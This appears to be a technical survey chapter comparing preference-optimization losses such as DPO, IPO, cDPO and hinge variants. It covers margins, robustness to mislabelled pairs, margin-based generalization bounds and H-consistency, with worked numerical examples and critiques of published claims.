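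Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate free parameter for each response, every optimum of the DPO loss has infinite margins, for any β. A larger β can slow the growth of the margins but does not give them a finite limit.

IPO replaces the log-odds with the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The average of Ψ is then a win rate between 0 and 1, so the margin between any two responses can't exceed 1/τ at the optimum. With only two equally common responses, the limit is half that, because half the comparisons pair a response with itself, where the win rate is 1/2. A response that always beats its rival therefore has an average win rate of 3/4, and the rival has 1/4. The margin is (3/4 − 1/4)/τ = 1/(2τ), the usual IPO target. A larger τ regularizes more strongly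 and brings the margin closer to zero.

Azar and colleagues show how to train toward these win rates without knowing them. They prove that regressing h on a single recorded label, coded 1 or 0 and divided by τ, changes the loss only by a constant. One label per pair is then enough, provided that errors average out across pairs. The proof requires both responses to be independent draws from the same distribution μ, so it doesn't cover a dataset that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's.

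### IPO with more than two responses

IPO also gives each response one score, so its margin for A over C must equal the sum of its margins for A over B and B over C. The separate targets for each pair don't generally add up this way, even under Bradley–Terry. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the targets for z are 0.2 and 0.4, which sum to 0.6. Bradley–Terry implies that people prefer A to C 78% of the time, which gives a target of 0.56. IPO resolves the mismatch by using average win rates, which depend on which responses people compared.

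Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show when this dependence does harm. If preferences grow steadily stronger along a single order, as they do under Bradley–Terry, IPO ranks the responses correctly for any sampling distribution, but otherwise it may not. Suppose A beats both B and C with 51% of the vote, while B beats C with 99%. When all three are equally common, B has an average win rate of 66% and A has 51%, so IPO favours B even though a majority prefers A to either rival. They prove that no fixed way of sampling avoids such failures for every set of preferences.

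DPO would favour B as well. When every pair is equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate, so they rank the responses in the same order as those win rates. IPO doesn't assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, but this doesn't make it better at following majority preferences.

Fisch and colleagues also point out that under IPO, adding a label consistent with the existing ones can shrink the gap between two responses. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, once each. IPO puts each of those pairs at the target, so A and C end up two targets apart. If we add a label saying that A beats C, that gap shrinks to 4/3 of a target, because the loss pulls this pair toward the target too. IPO also doesn't bound the gap between responses that nobody compared directly. In a chain of ten, the first and last end up nine targets apart. Neither effect arises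 with two responses per prompt, which is what most language-model datasets have.

### The experiments behind IPO

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandit problems, which have no prompts and only a few possible actions. They trained a softmax policy, with one parameter per action, for 18,000 steps of Adam, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

The main dataset had three actions and three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. For every value of τ tested, DPO converged to always choosing a. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when τ was large and moved toward a as τ shrank. This is what the theory predicts. At IPO's optimum, the margin between neighbouring actions is two thirds of the target, by the same averaging that produced the 4/3 above.

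Another experiment tested an action that never wins. DPO drove its probability to zero for every τ, whereas IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. Azar and colleagues consider actions that never win the more common problem in real data, since a response that appears only once and loses is one of them. The dataset printed for this experiment is probably a misprint, because it contains two actions that each beat the other once and omits the third, which doesn't match the description.

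The last test used four actions and a full table of preference probabilities, with a cycle among the first three. At τ = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth action, which beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO chose the first. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the first action's 99% win rate against the second, but the printed table doesn't support this explanation. The fourth action has both higher average log-odds (0.82 against 0.60) and a higher average win rate (69% against 50%), so DPO's optimum would also favour it if all pairs were equally common. Uneven sampling might explain DPO's choice, but the result is not good evidence about the log-odds.

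The bandit results confirm the algebra, in a setting that meets its assumptions almost perfectly.

### Does the argument carry over to language models?

The argument is about the optimum, but training may stop long before reaching it. Azar and colleagues used batches of nine drawn from three comparisons, so each comparison appeared about 54,000 times over 18,000 steps. Preference fine-tuning usually goes through its data only a few times, so DPO's margins stay finite.

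Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can curb the overfitting, but the same stopping time applies to every pair. In a simplified model that ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues show that the chosen response loses probability faster when it closely resembles the rejected one. Stopping early enough to protect such pairs may underfit pairs whose responses differ more.

Shared parameters weaken the argument further. The proposition about infinite margins assumes that each response has its own parameter, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. For example, 100 prompts might each offer a choice between a concise answer and a rambling one, with one label per prompt and 80 of the labels favoring the concise answer. If the model treats these pairs alike, the labels act like 100 votes on a single pair. DPO's best margin is then 13.9 nats at β = 0.1, as in the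 80% row of the table, and β works as intended.

This holds only until the model learns to tell the prompts apart. A large model can eventually memorize which 20 prompts have the unusual label, and each pair's label is then effectively unanimous. How much DPO overfits therefore depends on whether training ends before the model memorizes those labels. The estimation term in the bound of Wills and colleagues reflects the same risk, since it grows with the capacity to fit random labels.

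A model trained with IPO can memorize labels too. On the same 100 prompts, the best shared margin under IPO is 6 nats. A model that memorizes the labels instead ends with +10 on 80 prompts and −10 on the other 20, which is overfitting by any ordinary definition. IPO's target limits how far the model moves when it overfits but does not prevent overfitting, so Azar and colleagues' argument doesn't fully support their claim that IPO avoids "over-fitting to the preference dataset".

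RLHF starts from the same single labels, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues attribute its apparent robustness to the separate reward model. That model would also need infinite rewards to fit one-sided labels perfectly, but in practice developers regularize it and it underfits, so the reward differences stay finite. The KL penalty can then still limit the margin, with β controlling how strongly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental regularization.

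Fisch and colleagues based a method on this explanation. They first train a reward model, then train the language model with a squared loss so that its implicit-reward differences match the reward model's. IPO is the special case in which every chosen response has reward 1 and every rejected one has reward 0. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the distilled model beat the starting model in 65.6% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. When compared directly, distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of the time. Skipping the reward model therefore did little visible harm to DPO on this dataset.

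Nor does a finite target require a squared loss. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, argue that IPO keeps its KL control merely because it uses soft labels, meaning that it treats each recorded preference as less than certain. Conservative DPO (cDPO), a method due to Eric Mitchell, does this with the logistic loss:

−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z)

The cDPO loss is the average logistic loss from the start of the section with η replaced by 1 − ε, so its optimum is log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target is 22 nats. Past the target, the slope of cDPO never exceeds ε, while IPO's grows in proportion to the overshoot. The argument of Azar and colleagues is therefore a reason to doubt single labels, but not to prefer the squared loss as the way to do so.

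### Mislabelled pairs

Labels can conflict because of mistakes as well as genuine disagreement. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data is inconsistent.

Labeling mistakes have the same effect as disagreement when the model can't tell which labels are wrong. If everyone prefers the first response but 20% of labels are flipped at random, the 80% row of the table applies. *ROPO* (2024) uses this to prove that IPO is not noise-tolerant, meaning that flipped labels change its optimum. If a share ε of labels is flipped, IPO's best margin is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so here it falls from 10 nats to 6. The margin still favors the correct response as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. DPO's optimum also changes, from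 infinity to 13.9 nats, and on a single pair only the hinge loss keeps its optimum at 10 nats.

People often claim that IPO protects against individual labelling mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends it for noisy data because "a mislabeled pair gets bounded influence". This is true in one sense, because if the model memorizes a mislabelled pair, the optimal margin is 10 nats in the wrong direction under IPO but infinite under DPO.

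The claim is backwards for influence during training. The formulas in *3D-Properties* (2024) show that IPO's gradient is proportional to the distance from the target, so a wrong label has more influence the more strongly the model ranks the pair the other way. The slope grows in size from −8 at z = −3 to −22 at z = −10, whereas the slopes of DPO and the hinge never exceed 1 in size.

Fujisawa and colleagues reach the same conclusion using influence functions, which measure how much the learned parameters shift when a small share of flipped pairs is added to the data. In the worst case, where the model assigns the flipped label zero probability, a flipped pair's influence is bounded for DPO and unbounded for IPO.

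DPO is also vulnerable to mislabelled pairs. Its strongest updates go to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes it prone to overfitting the mislabelled ones. In an ordinary run, IPO and DPO may differ less than the theory suggests. IPO holds the margins of clean pairs near z = 1, so a flipped pair will often sit near −1, where the slope is twice its value at the first step. DPO's slope can also grow to at most twice its first-step value. IPO does much worse than DPO only when margins go well past the target, but on long responses a small shift in style is enough to cause this.

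A mistaken label stops affecting training only if the loss's slope falls to zero as the model's margin moves further against that label. Statisticians call such a loss redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that none of five existing methods, including DPO, IPO and cDPO, has this property. They propose one that does, Hölder-DPO, which multiplies DPO's gradient by a power of σ(z). The Savage loss is also redescending. The drawback of both losses is that the model also stops learning from pairs that are hard but correctly labelled.

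If a share ε of labels is flipped, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). The exact loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, and its slope fades to zero on pairs that the model ranks confidently against the label. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) shows that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this exact loss. The bound is convex, which makes it easier to minimize, but its slope stays nearly at full strength on a mislabelled pair. Unlike cDPO's loss, the exact loss has no finite target on a pair with a single label, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. A loss can therefore have a finite target without being resistant to wrong labels, and vice versa.

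## Does a larger margin mean better generalization?

In classical learning theory, a classifier that separates its training examples by a wide margin relative to the size of its weights should also get most new examples right. DPO keeps widening its margins, but long training also increases the size of the weights, so the wider margins don't necessarily mean that DPO generalizes better than losses with a target.

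### The margin bound for ranking

Suppose a scorer gives each response a number. Its margin on a pair is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, which for DPO is the scaled margin z. Mohri, in *Ranking*, a set of lecture slides, derives the standard bound for scorers of any kind. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the bound takes a simple form. Fix a threshold ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training pairs,

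share of new pairs ranked wrongly ≤ share of training pairs with margin at most ρ + 2ΛR / (ρ√n) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

The first term is a stricter training error, which counts a pair as an error unless the model ranks it correctly by more than ρ.

The second term is the complexity term, in which Λ bounds the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and R bounds the norm of the difference between two responses' features. In the general version, this term is 2/ρ times the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well scorers of the given kind could fit labels chosen by coin flips.

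The third term allows for an unlucky sample. It depends only on the number of pairs and on δ, the acceptable chance that the bound fails.

Suppose there are 10,000 training pairs, 5% of which have margins of at most 1, with R = 1, Λ = 10, ρ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The three terms are then 5%, 20% and 1.2%, so the model ranks at most about 26% of new pairs wrongly. Doubling every weight doubles every margin, so the same 5% of pairs now have margins of at most 2. With Λ = 20 and ρ = 2, the complexity term stays at 20% and the bound at 26%. If ρ stays at 1 instead, fewer pairs fall below the threshold, but the complexity term rises to 40%, which alone exceeds the original bound.

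Only the ratio of the margin to the norm, called the normalized margin, matters. Preference fine-tuning starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so the natural norm is the distance the weights have moved from the reference model. If responses are one token long and only the model's last layer is trained, z is exactly linear in the change in weights, and the normalized margin is the margin gained per unit of distance moved.

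Rudin and Schapire (2009) had earlier derived a similar bound in a different way in *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost*. They concluded that algorithms that maximize the ranking margin should generalize well, and they designed such an algorithm. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) extends the linear bound to a separate margin for each pair, but offers it as intuition rather than as a guarantee for its method.

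The bound assumes the pairs are independent draws. Some preference datasets violate this, for example when a rater ranks four responses and the developers split the ranking into six pairs. The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so a model with a smaller normalized margin may still rank new pairs better.

### What happens after the model ranks every pair correctly

Whether DPO's growing margins help therefore depends on whether the direction of the weights improves as their norm grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered this for linear models. They assumed that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, and showed that gradient descent on the logistic loss then behaves as

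w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where t is the number of steps and the remainder grows far more slowly than log t, if at all. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so its direction is the one with the largest normalized margin. It defines the maximum-margin separator, the solution that a support vector machine looks for. Nothing in the loss mentions this separator. Gradient descent tends toward it anyway, a tendency known as its implicit bias.

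This happens because the slope of the loss shrinks roughly as e⁻ᶻ when the margin z is large. If one pair has a margin of 5 and another has a margin of 10, the slope for the first is about 150 times as large. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. The pairs with the smallest margins come to supply nearly all of the gradient, so training keeps turning the weights in the direction that increases those pairs' margins.

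The direction changes very slowly. The norm grows as much between steps 10,000 and 1,000,000 as between steps 100 and 10,000. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the final one usually shrinks only as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues offer this slow convergence as a reason a classifier can keep improving long after its training loss looks negligible.

It also explains a confusing pattern in validation data. If the final separator gets even one validation example wrong, the loss on that example grows with the norm, so the total validation loss eventually rises like log t. The error rate can fall at the same time. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network that they trained to classify small images:

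| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter. Someone watching the loss would have stopped training too early, so the paper recommends watching the error rate instead. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 epochs, though, and the next 3,600 lowered the error rate by only 0.2 points.

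The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines this result with the margin bound, arguing that gradient descent finds the direction with the largest normalized margin and that predictors with large normalized margins generalize well. If this argument applies to DPO, growing margins do not harm ranking and may even improve it.

The argument depends on the shape of the loss's tail. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found the same limit for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of z, but not for losses with heavier tails. A margin shift like SimPO's does not change the limit in a linear model, because far out in the tail it acts like a higher learning rate.

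Whether training approaches the maximum-margin separator also depends on the optimizer. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, the usual choice for preference fine-tuning, on a small dataset for two million epochs, and the model classified every training example correctly without approaching that separator. Preference fine-tuning also trains many layers at once, whereas their extension to deep networks covers training only a single layer under restrictive conditions.

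### Three pairs and three separators

Losses with a target margin lead to different weights than losses without one. Training with the hinge loss stops at the first weights that give every pair at least its target margin. With the squared loss, a model with more parameters than pairs can usually match every pair's target margin exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero then finds the exact fit with the smallest norm.

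A small example shows that these solutions can be quite different. Each pair in the example has two numbers, one for how much more accurate the chosen response is than the rejected one and one for how much more detailed it is.

- Pair A: (1, 0)
- Pair B: (2, 1)
- Pair C: (3, 2)

The scorer has one weight for accuracy and one for detail, and both start at zero. The margin on pair B, for instance, is twice the accuracy weight plus the detail weight. The hinge and squared losses use a target margin of 1, and training takes very small steps.

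All three losses first move the weights in the direction (2, 1), because each loss counts all pairs equally at the start. Under the hinge loss, pair C reaches the target first and stops contributing, followed by pair B. Pair A then raises only the accuracy weight, until it reaches 1. Under the logistic loss, the detail weight levels off near 0.6 while the accuracy weight keeps growing, so the direction approaches (1, 0). Under the squared loss, the weights end at (1, −1), where every margin is exactly 1.

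| Loss | Final weights (accuracy, detail) | Margins on A, B, C | Smallest margin ÷ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | direction (1, 0), norm growing | in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 | 1.00 |
| Hinge | (1, 0.18) | 1, 2.18, 3.36 | 0.98 |
| Squared | (1, −1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.71 |

The squared loss gives detail a negative weight, even though no chosen response was less detailed than the rejected one. Pairs B and C have larger advantages in accuracy than pair A, and only a negative weight on detail can hold their margins down to 1. If the chosen response in a new pair is one unit more accurate and two units more detailed, the logistic and hinge solutions rank the pair correctly, but the squared solution gives it a margin of −1.

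The margin bound favours the logistic solution here, but we can't tell from the data which solution is right. If people's preferences in the three pairs are equally strong, the extra accuracy in B and C did not strengthen those preferences. A dislike of detail would explain why, and in that case the squared solution is correct. A language model also has far more than two features, so it could limit a margin without reversing the effect of any important feature.

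Training approaches the logistic solution slowly. When the accuracy weight reaches 3, the detail weight is still about a fifth as large. The ratio falls to about 0.06 when the accuracy weight reaches 10, but that takes roughly a thousand times as many steps. A short fine-tuning run would stop well before then, and its weights would reflect the shared starting direction more than the final separator.

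### Scale matters when the scorer also writes

For a classifier, the norm of the weights affects confidence but not the predicted class. A language model is different because its scores determine how often it produces each response. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's answers to some prompt open with empty flattery, and training mistakenly raises their log-ratio 5 nats above that of all other answers. They then make up 13% of the trained model's answers. If every difference in log-ratio doubles, the implicit reward still ranks every pair of answers as before, but the flattering ones now make up 96%.

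The same doubling would be welcome if the favoured answers were good. Scaling up amplifies whatever the model has learned, including its mistakes. It doesn't change the share of new pairs ranked correctly by implicit reward, though it can change the ranking by raw log-probability.

The classifier theory therefore implies that unbounded growth of the margin need not harm a model's ability to rank new pairs by implicit reward. This does not extend to the responses the model writes, which depend on the size of the margin as well as its sign.

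### A guarantee for noisy feedback

Soudry's result describes the end of a very long training run on clean data, but fine-tuning runs are short and many labels are wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies this case. It builds on *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024), their analysis of DPO without label noise, which also looks at models after a limited number of steps.

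The theorem covers DPO, IPO, SLiC and any other loss of the form f(z) that slopes downward at zero and has limited curvature for positive z. It assumes a simple setting in which each response is a single token, the network turns each prompt into a vector of length 1, and training changes only the last layer. The prompts form two clusters on a sphere. People prefer one token for the first cluster and the other token for the second. A share ε of the labels is flipped at random.

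Two quantities describe how easy the data are: the angle between the centres of the clusters, and γ, which measures how tightly each cluster is packed (it has nothing to do with SimPO's shift). For vectors of dimension d, the share of new pairs ranked wrongly is, with high probability, at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c, provided that the clusters are far enough apart and the noise rate is below one half by a gap that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N) for N training pairs. Noise doesn't appear in the formula for the error. It determines how many pairs the guarantee needs, a number that grows at least as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. Moving from 10% flipped labels to 40% multiplies it by 16.

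When half the labels are wrong, the expected error is exactly 50%. Flipping every label reverses every update, and therefore every prediction on new pairs, so the expected errors at noise rates ε and 1 − ε sum to 1. At ε = 1/2 the two are equal, so each is 50%. A similar analysis covers labels that are uncertain rather than flipped, where the chance of an unusual label depends on how close the two responses are in reward.

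The theorem doesn't show whether a loss with a target generalizes differently from one without. At the start of training, the weights move toward the difference between the average vectors of the two labelled groups. The loss affects this step only through its slope at zero, f′(0), which changes the speed of the movement but not its direction. Im and Li limit training to a period in which the decision boundary can barely turn. Under the hinge loss, the boundary doesn't turn at all during this period, because no pair has yet reached the target.

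That period is very short. The conditions for DPO imply that no scaled margin can exceed about 0.01, which at β = 0.1 is an unscaled margin of 0.1 nats. At that point, the DPO loss has fallen by less than 1% from its starting value. Practical runs train much further, although Im and Li describe their setting as close to practice because practitioners also stop after a limited number of steps.

The conditions also require so much data that the theorem gives no guarantee at realistic sample sizes. Let φ be half the angle between the cluster centres. The theorem requires cos φ to be below 1/5, so that the clusters are well separated, and tan φ to be at most √log N. Together, these imply that N exceeds e²⁴, or about 26 billion pairs. The condition on the noise rate separately requires more than ten million pairs, even if every label is correct.

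Im and Li drew 512-dimensional vectors from two clusters and trained a linear model for 10 epochs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, repeating each setting 100 times. With tight clusters, accuracy stayed high over a wide range of noise rates, then dropped toward 50% as the rate approached one half. With looser clusters or fewer samples, accuracy began to fall at much lower noise rates.

They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs on datasets built by Anthropic, with replies of at most six tokens. One dataset tested for a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other for a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that never communicate. The model's internal vectors for agreeing and disagreeing statements were 5.1 units apart on the safety dataset and 18.3 on the acausal trade dataset, where accuracy also withstood more noise. An instruction-tuned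 version of the model separated the statements more widely and was more robust, while a three-billion-parameter model separated them less and was less robust.

The same pattern appeared with all three losses, which is good evidence that label noise does less damage when the model already represents the two kinds of prompt differently. The evidence about targets is weak, because the replies were far shorter than ordinary chat responses and β was 0.1 for every loss, making the target 5 nats for IPO and 10 nats for SLiC.

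### Where the bounds become vacuous

For large networks, the margin bound on the error rate is usually vacuous, meaning it is higher than the error rate of guessing, because these networks can memorize their training data. Suppose a model can reach a margin of ρ on every training pair whatever the labels are, even if they are random. Its Rademacher complexity is then at least ρ. The complexity term in the bound is 2/ρ times that, so the bound is at least 2, or an error rate of 200%.

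A finite target doesn't fix the bound, because a model can memorize labels under IPO too. The same calculation then applies with ρ set just below the target. A limit on how far the weights can move would help if it were strict enough to prevent the model from fitting random labels. Early stopping or a penalty on the size of the change can provide such a limit.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) makes the general point that bounds of this kind can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. Such bounds must hold for every model in a class, including ones that training would never find. Im and Li avoid this requirement by analyzing the training process itself, but their analysis covers only the start of training.

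Bounds specific to DPO have a similar problem. Wills and colleagues clip the scores at a limit B, and the sampling term in their finite-sample guarantee is proportional to log(1 + e²ᴮ), which is close to 2B unless B is small. With B = 5, 60,000 pairs and 95% confidence, that term alone allows an excess loss of 0.11. Their calibration inequality converts this into a possible shortfall in ranking accuracy of 47 percentage points, so if the best achievable accuracy is 100%, the trained model is guaranteed only 53%. This leaves out the term for the network's complexity, which they don't evaluate. With B = 1, the shortfall is 22 points, but the guarantee then applies only if the true scores also fit within that narrower range.

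*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead bounds the error in estimated reward differences. The bound grows with the number of prompts, with the square of the number of possible responses, and exponentially with the largest reward. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses, and the square of that is about 6 × 10¹⁸, far more than the number of examples in any preference dataset.

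Both of these bounds get worse as the range of scores widens, but this doesn't justify a target margin, because the bounds concern the logistic loss and the size of reward differences, which are both harder to control when scores are large. A confident mistake adds more to the logistic loss than a hesitant one, and when nearly everyone agrees, the labels carry little information about how strong the preference is. Ordering responses correctly is easier, and a wide range of scores does not by itself make it harder.

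In all of these results, the margin is a by-product of training. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, unless the loss itself requires a margin, a neural network can bring the loss close to its minimum and still rank pairs wrongly.

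## Is a target margin needed to rank responses correctly?

Mohri and Zhong's proof of this claim holds, but it relies on a pair that no available model can separate, even with a margin in the loss. They add a margin shift inside an unbounded loss, so their theory gives little support to the finite targets of hinge losses and IPO.

### A guarantee for the models one can train

The calibration inequality for DPO compares a model with the best conceivable predictor. No real network can produce every pattern of scores, so it is more relevant to compare a model with the best one of its own kind. H-consistency makes that comparison. H stands for a class of models, such as all the models that one network can become as its weights change. A loss is H-consistent if every model in H satisfies

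ranking error − lowest ranking error in H ≤ Γ(average loss − lowest average loss in H)

The ranking error is the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. For DPO, the score used to rank the responses is the implicit reward. Γ is a fixed increasing function with Γ(0) = 0, so a model that nearly minimizes the loss must rank nearly as well as any model in H. The full definition adds a correction to each side, called the minimizability gap, because a single model has to handle all the pairs, and this gap is zero when there is only one pair.

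### A pair that no model can separate

The impossibility proof makes two main assumptions about H. First, for any pair, some model in H ranks it correctly. Second, for any positive number ε, however small, there is a pair on which no model in H produces a score difference as large as ε. Mohri and Zhong call the second property equicontinuity and regard it as typical of neural networks, which tend to give similar scores to similar inputs.

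Suppose the data consist of one such pair, with ε = 0.01, and everyone prefers the first response. The best model in H scores that response at most 0.01 higher, so its logistic loss is at least 0.688. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693. The losses differ by at most 0.005, but the best model has a ranking error of 0% and the other has an error of 100%, because a tie counts as an error. A smaller ε brings the losses closer together without changing the ranking errors. Γ must therefore be at least 1 everywhere, so even a perfect loss guarantees nothing about the ranking error.

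Equicontinuity is a doubtful assumption for language models. Even when two responses to "What is 2 + 2?" differ only in their last token, a model can give "4" a probability near 1 and "5" a probability near 0. Because tokens are discrete, a network can separate any two different responses by a wide margin unless something limits the size of its weights.

### Adding a margin

One way to restore the guarantee is to restrict H to models that separate every pair by at least γ nats. A model that ranks a pair wrongly then has a margin of −γ or worse. If everyone agrees on the pair, its logistic loss exceeds that of a model with a margin of +γ by at least

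log(1 + e^(βγ)) − log(1 + e^(−βγ)) = βγ

Mohri and Zhong extend this argument to pairs on which people disagree, and obtain

excess ranking error ≤ excess loss / (βγ)

when the minimizability gaps are zero. With β = 0.1 and γ = 10, an excess loss of 0.02 allows at most 2 percentage points of extra ranking error. The calibration inequality in the earlier section allowed 20 points for the same excess loss, although it measured that excess against a stronger competitor. With γ = 1, the new bound also allows 20.

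Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that a continuous network can't meet this condition unless its preferences never change. Suppose a model scores the brief answer higher for one prompt and the detailed answer higher for another. If one prompt could change smoothly into the other, the difference between the two scores would have to pass through zero. The difference can jump past zero in decision trees and in networks whose scores are rounded to multiples of γ, but ordinary language models are not built this way.

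They therefore put the margin in the loss instead, replacing f(z) with f(z − γ), where γ is now in the same units as z. This is the margin shift of SimPO. If a model ranks a pair wrongly, z is zero or negative, so the shifted loss is at least f(−γ). It follows that

share of pairs ranked wrongly ≤ average shifted loss / f(−γ)

The right-hand side of the published bound has two parts, the model's excess loss divided by f(−γ) and the approximation gap. The gap remains even for the best model in H because models in H may be unable to produce differences as large as γ.

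On the pair from the impossibility proof, the approximation gap accounts for almost the whole bound. With γ = 1, the best model has a shifted logistic loss of at least 1.306, and f(−1) is 1.313. Dividing the first by the second shows that the bound allows an error of 99.4% even with no excess loss. The shifted loss is therefore no more informative about this pair than the ordinary logistic loss.

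A bound of this type also holds without a shift (γ = 0). The same argument then shows that the share of pairs ranked wrongly is at most the average DPO loss divided by log 2 (about 0.69). A model with an average DPO loss of 0.07 therefore ranks at most about 10% of those pairs wrongly. For the logistic loss, the coefficient that multiplies the average loss rises only to 1/log 2, or about 1.44, as the smallest margin approaches zero, although Mohri and Zhong write that it "explodes".

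Some losses need a margin. The loss max(0, −z) is already zero when the model scores both responses equally, so a model can minimize it without learning to rank them. Shifting this loss by 1 adds a margin and gives the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). The logistic and squared losses already slope downward at z = 0, which is enough to start separating the responses.

### Letting the margins go to infinity

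The approximation gap disappears if the dataset is finite, some model in H ranks every pair correctly, and H allows scores to be multiplied by any positive number. Scaling up the scores then drives the shifted loss to zero. Mohri and Zhong think this describes language models well, because logits (the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities) have no upper limit.

But unlimited scaling contradicts equicontinuity. If some model in H ranks a pair correctly and its scores can grow without limit, H can separate that pair by any amount. The impossibility proof and its remedy therefore never apply to the same class of models. When scaling is possible, ordinary DPO can also drive its loss to zero, and the bound with γ = 0 then guarantees a correct ranking. Mohri and Zhong note, citing Soudry and colleagues, that gradient descent on exponential losses tends to increase the separation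 even when the loss doesn't require it.

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to prevent margins from growing without limit. The two papers differ on infinite margins because H-consistency measures only the ranking error, which scaling doesn't change, no matter how far it moves the model from the reference model.

Mohri and Zhong classify IPO as a margin-shifted loss and attribute its robustness to the built-in target, but their theorem requires a loss that never increases as the margin grows, and IPO's loss rises past the target. The main step of the proof still works for IPO because (z − 1)² is at least 1 whenever the margin z is zero or negative, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly is at most the average IPO loss. However, this bound becomes useless when margins go far past the target. A model with z = 3 on every pair ranks them all correctly, but its average IPO loss is 4, so the bound on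 its error rate is 400%. The truncated quadratic, which is flat past the target, has zero loss on the same model and so guarantees a perfect ranking. Penalizing overshoot doesn't improve this guarantee, so the reason to do it must be to keep the model close to the reference model.

### The margin-capacity profile

If the scores are limited after all, some losses give tighter bounds than others. Let K be the largest score difference that any model in H can produce, and suppose that the shift γ is larger than K. The margin-capacity profile is the ratio

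ρ = f(K − γ) / f(−γ)

It equals the bound on ranking error for a model that ranks every pair correctly and does so by the full K. With K = 2, the profiles are:

| Loss | Formula for ρ | γ = 4 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | about 1 − K/γ | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Squared hinge (truncated quadratic) | (1 − K/(1 + γ))² | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Cubic hinge | (1 − K/(1 + γ))³ | 0.22 | 0.74 |

Mohri and Zhong conclude that losses that rise more steeply for wrongly ranked pairs are better for models with limited scores. They put the cubic hinge first, the squared hinge and IPO next, and DPO's logistic loss last.

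The model in this example makes no ranking errors under any of the losses, so the table compares only how tight the bounds are. Each bound gets looser as γ grows. By Mohri and Zhong's formula, the profile of the polynomial hinges tends to 1 for large margins, as it does for losses with an upper limit, although they state that it decays to zero.

Steep losses put a lot of weight on mislabelled pairs. Between z = 0 and z = −3, the slope of the cubic hinge increases sixteenfold, compared with fourfold for the squared loss and less than twofold for the logistic loss. The profile doesn't account for this, so on its own it would favour ever higher powers. A tenth-power hinge, for example, would score 0.006 at γ = 4.

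For the logistic loss, Mohri and Zhong derive an approximate best shift of K + (1/β) log(ε/(βK)), where ε is now the excess loss. For β = 1, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 5.4. Because they believe K is very large for modern language models, they recommend making γ as large as stable training allows.

That advice depends on the excess loss staying the same as γ grows. If the model's scores don't change, a larger shift loosens the bound. For example, if z = 3 on every pair, the logistic bound on the ranking error is 7% with no shift, 15% with γ = 2 and 33% with γ = 4. A larger shift tightens the bound only if training with it widens the margins, which again moves the model further from the reference model.

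### Which pairs did the accuracy test use?

Mohri and Zhong tested the predicted order of the losses on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF). They trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, and set the margin to 1. Over five runs, the average ranking accuracy, presumably by implicit reward, was:

| Loss | Final accuracy |
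|---|---|
| DPO | 71.6% |
| IPO | 94.5% |
| Cubic hinge | 99.7% |

The 99.7% figure almost certainly comes from training pairs, though the paper doesn't state whether the pairs were training or held-out. No method in the paper reached 80% on held-out pairs from two other datasets. The labels in HH-RLHF are also so noisy that a model could reach 99.7% on new pairs only by predicting the labelling mistakes too.

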